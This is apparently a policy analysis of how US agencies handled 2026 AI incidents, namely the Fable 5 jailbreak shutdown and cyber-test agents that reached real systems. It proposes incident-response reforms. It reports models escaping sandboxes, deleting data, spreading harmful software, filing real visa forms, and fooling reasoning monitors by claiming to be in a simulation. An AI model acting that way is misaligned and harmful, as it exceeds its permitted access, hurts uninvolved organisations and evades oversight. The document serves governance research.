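Anthropic had a stake in that result, so officials could not simply take its word for it. But the company had compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of 12 June, and the government's own testers could probably have done the same almost as quickly. Without that comparison, officials knew that a safeguard had failed but not how much the failure mattered. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. That explains the concern about the model, but not why this jailbreak was an emergency.

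In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government needed a standard procedure for testing such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy, even if its technical case was sound. Without one, it had to take one technology company's word over another's. He proposes a new agency, set up by statute, to review the security of AI models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems. A British member of parliament said that his country's hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5.

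Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June letter. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that label unlawful and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the June letter, and Sacks denied that the label and the letter were connected. But the suspicion is harder to dismiss now that a court has found that the government acted unlawfully against the same company a few months before the letter.

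### Was using the model an export?

Export lawyers call this kind of licence letter an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. It had never used one so broadly.

The letter cited legal authorities that fit it poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two. One is a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other is a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

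Even if those authorities applied, Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The clearest example is handing over an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Fable 5's users never received the weights; they sent questions over the internet and got answers. Commerce had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

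The department had two possible replies. First, users can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a rival on the answers, so access might eventually reveal the technology. Second, the answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, raises the second argument and calls the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

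No court has decided whether Anthropic had to obey the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that relied on Anthropic's models, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to strike down the order and claiming "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). According to its law firm, Spencer Fane, Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. A future Commerce secretary could therefore send the same letter, and the company receiving it would be as unsure as Anthropic was whether it had to obey.

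### A different route from the June order

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accuses the administration of bypassing the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 and using the fastest and least accountable tool it had. The criticism is only partly fair, because the review would not have covered a model already on sale, and the agencies in charge were still designing it on 12 June.

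Still, the two routes had little in common. The Treasury, a joint lead under the order, received the warning, but President Trump told Lutnick to act because Commerce had a power that could take effect the same day. The administration also imposed a compulsory licence on a single company by letter, though the order had authorised no such licence.

The letter soon affected other companies. After a government request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By mid-July officials were reportedly deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from both companies, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary (CNBC, relayed in Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). In August many details of the new review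 process were still confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

### Fast or improvised?

Commerce's order held up much better than the El Paso closure once other agencies had been heard, and it probably could not have been prevented by a single phone call. It stayed in force for two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users and eighteen days for Fable 5, and the government lifted it only after Anthropic had made changes that several agencies had examined.

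The reasons given for the order soon changed. On 12 June an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Within days Sacks was describing the problem as a jailbreak that Anthropic could fix. Anthropic therefore could not know on 12 June whether ending the shutdown depended on the government's work or its own.

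The export control was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. It shut the model down in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer able to verify nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving its American customers.

The response was fast because one department held a power that took effect at once and the president told its head to use it. But officials improvised the assessment, the legal theory and the conditions for lifting the order, all of which a procedure written beforehand could have supplied without adding a day's delay.

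### Models that entered real systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own testing, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a practice system and told the model it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, the model did have access, and it entered a real organisation's systems instead.

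One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's data. The third model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

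On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its automated search had missed a group of test records, which staff found in August while preparing files for an outside investigator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In its September account, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges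 that the rates could differ in a real setting.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

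### Who was told, and who investigated

In its July account, Anthropic did not name any public authority it had told. It may have told some privately, since it was already working closely with several agencies. But it had few duties to report, because California's reporting law probably did not apply, as in the payroll example. A month earlier, as part of the agreement that brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic had promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but that promise did not cover a test that went wrong inside the company.

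The only outside investigation that Anthropic announced was by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their agreement gives METR wide access to records and staff for eight weeks and can be extended. This access is generous, but it depends on the company's consent, whereas an airline cannot choose whether the National Transportation Safety Board investigates its crash. Anthropic revised its own July explanation, which is evidence of its candour but also a reason for a public body to have its own access to the records. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents followed in October.

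### Both episodes on the timeline

| | The shutdown | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 11 June: Jassy tells Bessent; the NSA may have raised concerns earlier | By 30 July, when Anthropic publishes |
| Recognition as a crisis | 11–12 June | No public record |
| Settlement of who acts | 12 June: Trump directs Lutnick | No public record |
| First protective action | 12 June: licence letter | No official one known; Anthropic stops its cyber tests on 23 July |
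| Control | 30 June: controls lifted | Uncertain; tests stop on 23 July, but newer models still misbehave in simulations |
| Power without the other agency? | Yes, on a disputed legal basis | FBI could investigate; no agency could clearly stop the tests |
| Waited for another body? | Not to act, but the return needed several agencies' approval | No record of it |
| Quick action after settlement? | Yes, the same day | Nothing to measure |

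For the shutdown, jurisdictional delay was less than a day, and officials spent much of that time trying to persuade Anthropic. The number of agencies involved may have delayed the lifting of the order more than its issuance, but the formula does not measure delays in lifting an order. Counting the letter as the first protective action also assumes that it reduced harm, and it reduced very little if Anthropic was right about the other models.

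The formula gives no figure for the test incidents because there is no public date on which officials recognised them as a crisis. The answers to the three questions point to a gap, since no agency clearly had the power to stop the tests and no law clearly required a report. A reporting duty alone would not have helped much, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months and the April one for about three. Anthropic found three of the four incidents within a day of starting to look, so a duty to check test records regularly would have saved far more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

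Checks can fail too. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a test. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

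## What the record predicts for a serious AI incident, and who should lead

At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 did not notice, but the victims of a serious AI incident would, and a hospital, a bank and a foreign firm would each call a different authority. We can use a hypothetical incident, assembled from parts of real ones, to estimate how the response time would be spent and how many hours a lead agency could save.

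### A weekend in February 2027

Suppose that on a Friday evening a Californian developer tests how well an unreleased model can hack a practice network. As in the real incidents, somebody has left the network connected to the internet, and the AI agent treats real systems as part of the exercise. It plants small programs on the machines it enters. The model directs these programs from the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the spread by switching it off.

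| Time | Event | Who knows | Who must hear, and by when | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The agent leaves the practice network | Nobody, though the developer's records show it | Nobody yet | The developer |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | It enters a hospital network; laboratory and appointment systems fail overnight | Hospital staff, who suspect an outage | Federal health department within 60 days, if patient data leaked | The hospital, for its own machines |
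| Saturday, 2 p.m. | It reaches a bank through a shared billing supplier | The bank's security team, which calls the FBI at 8 p.m. | Federal bank regulator within 36 hours of the bank judging the incident serious | The bank, for its own machines |
| Sunday, 8 a.m. | It enters a Dutch logistics firm | The firm and the Dutch authorities | Data protection regulator, within the 72 hours set in 2016, if personal data leaked | The firm, for its own machines |
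| Sunday, 8 p.m. | The bank's investigators trace the commands to the developer, which stops the model by 10 p.m. | The bank, the developer and the FBI | Perhaps California, New York and the EU's AI Office, within one to fifteen days | The developer; Commerce could restrict foreign access |
| Monday, 6 a.m. | Federal officials connect the three break-ins and call an emergency meeting | The FBI, CISA and the White House | No further duty | As on Sunday |

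By noon on Monday the agencies agree on who does what, and at 4 p.m. CISA publishes a warning that tells other organisations what to look for. This is seventy hours after the escape and eighteen hours after the developer stopped the model. The warning still matters because the agent's programs and the passwords it stole may be in networks that nobody has checked.

No public body would hear of a serious AI incident for the first 26 hours, and officials would need another 34 to recognise it as a crisis. Agencies would then spend six hours arguing over who should act and four preparing the warning, so the dispute would account for about a twelfth of the 70-hour wait. These figures are guesses, but the egg, meningitis and infant formula cases followed the same pattern.

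The hospital loses the first hours looking for an ordinary fault. During a run of connectivity failures in November 2026, Brest (2026) reported in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* that an outage and an attack can look the same in the moment. The victims then report to different places, as Buzbee's theory predicts. The hospital calls its software supplier, the bank calls the FBI, and the Dutch firm calls The Hague. Two days is also an optimistic guess for tracing the agent to its source, since OpenAI needed about a week in the Hugging Face case.

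The legal duties to report fit the event badly. Under California's definition of an incident, the developer's duty depends on whether anybody was harmed in a hospital it has never dealt with. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, although OpenAI did notify the EU. The EU could therefore receive the developer's formal report before the US government did. Even in the EU, the duty to report a break-in rests on the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls these the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling, but neither binds companies.

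By Monday the national cyber plan would apply. A hospital turning patients away would probably put the incident at level 3 ("orange") or above on the federal scale, and an imminent threat to lives would make it level 5 ("black"), according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The FBI's job under the plan is to pursue the culprit, but the culprit here is a company that wants to help and holds most of the evidence. Government technicians would want its engineers to explain everything, while its lawyers would advise them to say little to the FBI. The plan doesn't assign anyone to deal with a developer that is both a suspect and a witness, and that can also shut the system down.

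The longest argument would come after the warning, over when the developer may resume the tests it has stopped. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to verify and strengthen containment first, but leave each company to judge whether it has done so. The bank's regulator, the hospital, the NSA, California and the AI Office would all have views on the decision, but no agreed way to combine them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The hospital, for example, could ask what the agent had done to its machines, but the guidance would not require the developer to answer.

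### A model nobody can switch off

Now suppose the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and copies the whole model to each machine powerful enough to run it. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads".

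Nobody could order an effective halt. The original developer has no control over the copies, and an export letter would come too late for a model already on thousands of computers. Containing it would take many small steps, with hospitals disconnecting machines, software makers fixing the flaws it uses, and cloud companies shutting down the computers it has rented. The first useful official step would be a CISA warning, along with an order to federal agencies like the one that disconnected Orion within a day.

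The evidence would be in the victims' records, and such records were often missing after SolarWinds. Reporting laws aimed at the largest developers would produce no report if none of those developers had a connection to the event. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them.

A turf dispute is less likely in this version, because the case looks like an ordinary computer worm and the cyber plan assigns most of the work. It would also help that many agencies and companies would be watching, since any of them might spot the worm first. But the harm would last much longer, and officials might never be able to say the last copy is gone.

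### Harm outside computer networks

An agent can also do damage without breaking into anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test, disclosed by Anthropic in October 2026, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

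Suppose the practice system had belonged to a pharmacy supplier, and the agent had used a valid login to send forty real pharmacies the wrong dosing instructions. Patients in five states fall ill. Doctors tell state health departments, which call the CDC. The FDA and the state pharmacy boards share jurisdiction, as they did before the meningitis outbreak. CISA has no obvious role, because nobody has attacked a network.

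Officials would take longest to discover that an AI system was involved. Tennessee traced the 2012 outbreak in about eight days by finding a drug that the patients had in common. Here the patients would have only an instruction in common, and the drugs would pass every laboratory test. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that investigators may often be unable to tell whether an incident is "AI-driven at all".

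The government has practised for a different kind of incident. In CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, more than 50 experts spent four hours responding to a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the exercise's definition of an incident, which covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of such a system or its information. An agent that was working normally but sent bad instructions would probably fall outside that definition.

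### Predictions that could fail

The earlier cases support seven predictions about the next serious incident in which an agent runs on its developer's own servers.

| Prediction | Case behind it | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, a victim or a hosting company stops the agent before any agency takes a protective step | Anthropic's halt to its tests, July 2026 | An official order or warning comes first |
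| Officials lose more time before recognising the crisis than in settling who acts | Eggs, meningitis, infant formula | Dated records show a longer wait after recognition |
| The first compulsory federal step uses a power that Congress wrote for something else | The export letter of June 2026 | Officials use a power written for AI |
| The sharpest dispute is over lifting restrictions | The return of Fable 5 | Agencies lift them within three days, or argue longer over imposing them |
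| Officials give the public conflicting explanations within a day | El Paso | One explanation stands for a week |
| More than two weeks pass before one named person leads the clean-up | SolarWinds | The president names somebody sooner |
| The developer corrects its first account of the cause | Anthropic's July explanation | An outside investigation confirms the first account |

The prediction about recognition has the most supporting cases, though they are well known partly because they went badly. The prediction about lifting restrictions is based on a single episode, and El Paso is evidence against it because the FAA lifted that closure overnight. The last prediction has support from outside AI. Egan and colleagues note that when Chinese hackers entered American government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, the company published a mistaken explanation of how they got in.

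If no federal official compels anyone to do anything, the prediction about borrowed powers will not be tested. If most of the other predictions fail, the cases in food, drugs, drones and cybersecurity are a poor guide to AI, and arguments for any particular remedy based on them are much weaker.

### Where the comparisons break down

The clearest difference between an AI incident and the earlier cases is speed. The formula for jurisdictional delay measures only hours, so it doesn't show how much harm a delay causes. Six hours of argument would have made almost no difference to the egg recall, because the hens went on laying at the same rate. If an AI agent entered one new organisation every hour, the same six hours would mean six more victims. A dispute that takes up a twelfth of the wait could cause much more than a twelfth of the damage, particularly if the number of victims was doubling.

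Evidence is also harder to get in an AI incident. The FDA could buy milk in shops and swab Abbott's factory, but investigators cannot buy a sample of a developer's test records. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide "how, when, and what to report" after such escapes. Earlier investigators could often date the first warning from an inspection report or a doctor's call, but in an AI incident that date may depend on a company's candour.

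The cases also provide little evidence about how to protect people in other countries. A recall of baby formula mostly protects the country that orders it. When Commerce acted against Fable 5, it cut off hospitals in Britain that had no say in the decision, and in the February scenario the Dutch firm was never a customer. The Dutch government could demand answers but could not switch off a server in California. Washington has at least begun to prepare for incidents that involve its main rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China.

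### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Who would lead | Main change to the February weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory review agency (Rasser) | A new agency built on CAISSI | Somebody can legally order a halt, and a deadline governs when tests resume |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | CISA | The developer already has a federal contact and access to emergency help |
| Incident-response plan (Egan and colleagues) | CAISSI for AI risks; CISA for response playbooks | Officials and companies have rehearsed; investigators can later demand records |
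| Evaluators and blocking powers (Amodei) | A government agency, with licensed testers | An evaluator inside the company might notice the escape on Friday night |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A Department of Artificial Intelligence | The test might be illegal; if not, one department receives the report |
| Existing agencies and voluntary reporting | Each agency in its own field | Laboratories have one agreed channel for reporting |

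Rasser's agency would have fixed leadership terms and protected funding. If it faced a credible, acute threat, it could open a 72-hour review and then order temporary measures, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. Its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. It would reserve emergency orders for the gravest cases, while a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

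Seventy-two hours looks too slow for an agent that reached three victims in 38 hours. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against test results it already held. That answer is weaker for a model still in development, because his standard review happens in the 30 days before release. His timetable would help most from Monday onwards, when officials have to decide whether testing can restart. Critics also expect industry to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown, which is already a form of capture.

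Staffing is a harder problem. Rasser reports that CAISSI has about 30 staff and cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year, many times its present budget. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a similar framework from OpenAI because it reads like a list of obligations but is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Giving an agency emergency powers before it has testers would be an example of missing a prerequisite.

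Most of the argument over review is about whether a model should be released. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would have CAISSI filter out unsafe models before the public gets them, and the free-market James Madison Institute objected in May to that kind of government approval. Neither position would determine what happens when a model escapes during testing.

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading on cyber threats. The designation would give developers free incident response services and threat intelligence. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that naming any federal lead for AI security would start a turf war. Johnson also notes the growing roles of Commerce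 and the Treasury. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, responds that CISA already manages eight sectors and is equipped to coordinate across all departments.

Her answer fits the February weekend fairly well, since the hospital and the bank belong to sectors that CISA helps coordinate. But the proposal mainly protects AI companies from attackers. A designation would not let CISA order the developer to stop, and it would give an agency already short of staff another industry to look after.

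Egan and colleagues propose that CISA add AI incidents to its playbooks and define them to include failures of AI systems as well as attacks on them. Companies and agencies would hold regular exercises. A full-time AI Security Review Board with subpoena power would investigate incidents afterwards, and companies that cooperated would get some liability protection.

The investigation board that CNAS proposes would not stop an AI agent during an incident, and the precedent for it is discouraging. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished only three major investigations before the government dismissed its members, and companies grew reluctant to share information with it. That board was part-time and could not compel anyone to talk, and CNAS's design is meant to fix both weaknesses. The new board could also check the developer's first account of the cause, which no American agency now has a clear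 general power to do.

Amodei's proposal would regulate more of what happens inside the companies. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that outside evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" and that the government could block releases and internal training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. It is the only one of the six plans aimed directly at the first 26 hours. Anthropic found most of its own incidents quickly once it looked, so an evaluator who searched test records every night might have caught the agent before it reached the bank.

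Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the blocking power close to a licence to train, and a court has already found that the government that would hold it treated Anthropic unlawfully. Amodei accepts the danger and asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also paired a power to block deployments with safeguards against its misuse. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and could afford them more easily than a small rival, so Congress has reason to hear from others before copying its draft. OpenAI's leaders published a competing essay the same day that called for shared limits on capability but, by Parekh's account, named no government enforcer.

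Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping plan in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. Courts could object to the ban. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American judges rarely allow. They also write that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights and that the Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for classifying research, which gives the bill's supporters a partial reply. In practice, the new department would still share the February incident with hospital and bank regulators, while also dealing with the disruption of being set up.

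The administration prefers to use the agencies it has. Scott Kupor doubts that detailed legislation would stay current, and he warned in his interview with Curi that it could have unintended consequences. Hoefer reports that in October the Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and that it put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing a way for them to report. Supporters of this approach can point to the visa forms, which Anthropic itself reported to the government, and to the speed of the June letter.

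But no statute makes that "must" binding. Rasser recalls that Michael had called Amodei "a liar" on social media, so a company might hesitate to send Michael an account of its worst mistake. The existing emergency powers are a doubtful basis too. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed several that might serve, including the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers, but concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so they would not cover a test in California. Lawfare doubts that courts would accept either law as a basis for compulsory vetting of models.

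### Who should lead

No single body is suited to lead in all three versions of the incident. CISA is the natural lead when harm spreads through networks, because it already has that job and the contacts to do it. Where the harm is physical, the affected industry's regulator should lead, with AI specialists on call. The federal government still lacks a body to deal with the developer, one that can get the records, order a temporary halt and decide by a fixed date whether work may resume. CAISI has the most relevant expertise, and Rasser's safeguards would suit it, but naming it lead agency without those powers would leave it without the authority to act, as the FDA was with tobacco in 2000.

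Even that body would save few of the first sixty hours. Requiring developers to search their test records, with evaluators embedded in their companies to check that they do, would probably save more, no matter who received the reports.

Both need legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto whatever AI rules a Democratic Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Michael's reporting process needs no vote. It could require one office to take reports at any hour and pass each one to CISA, the FBI, the victims' regulators and affected foreign governments within an hour.
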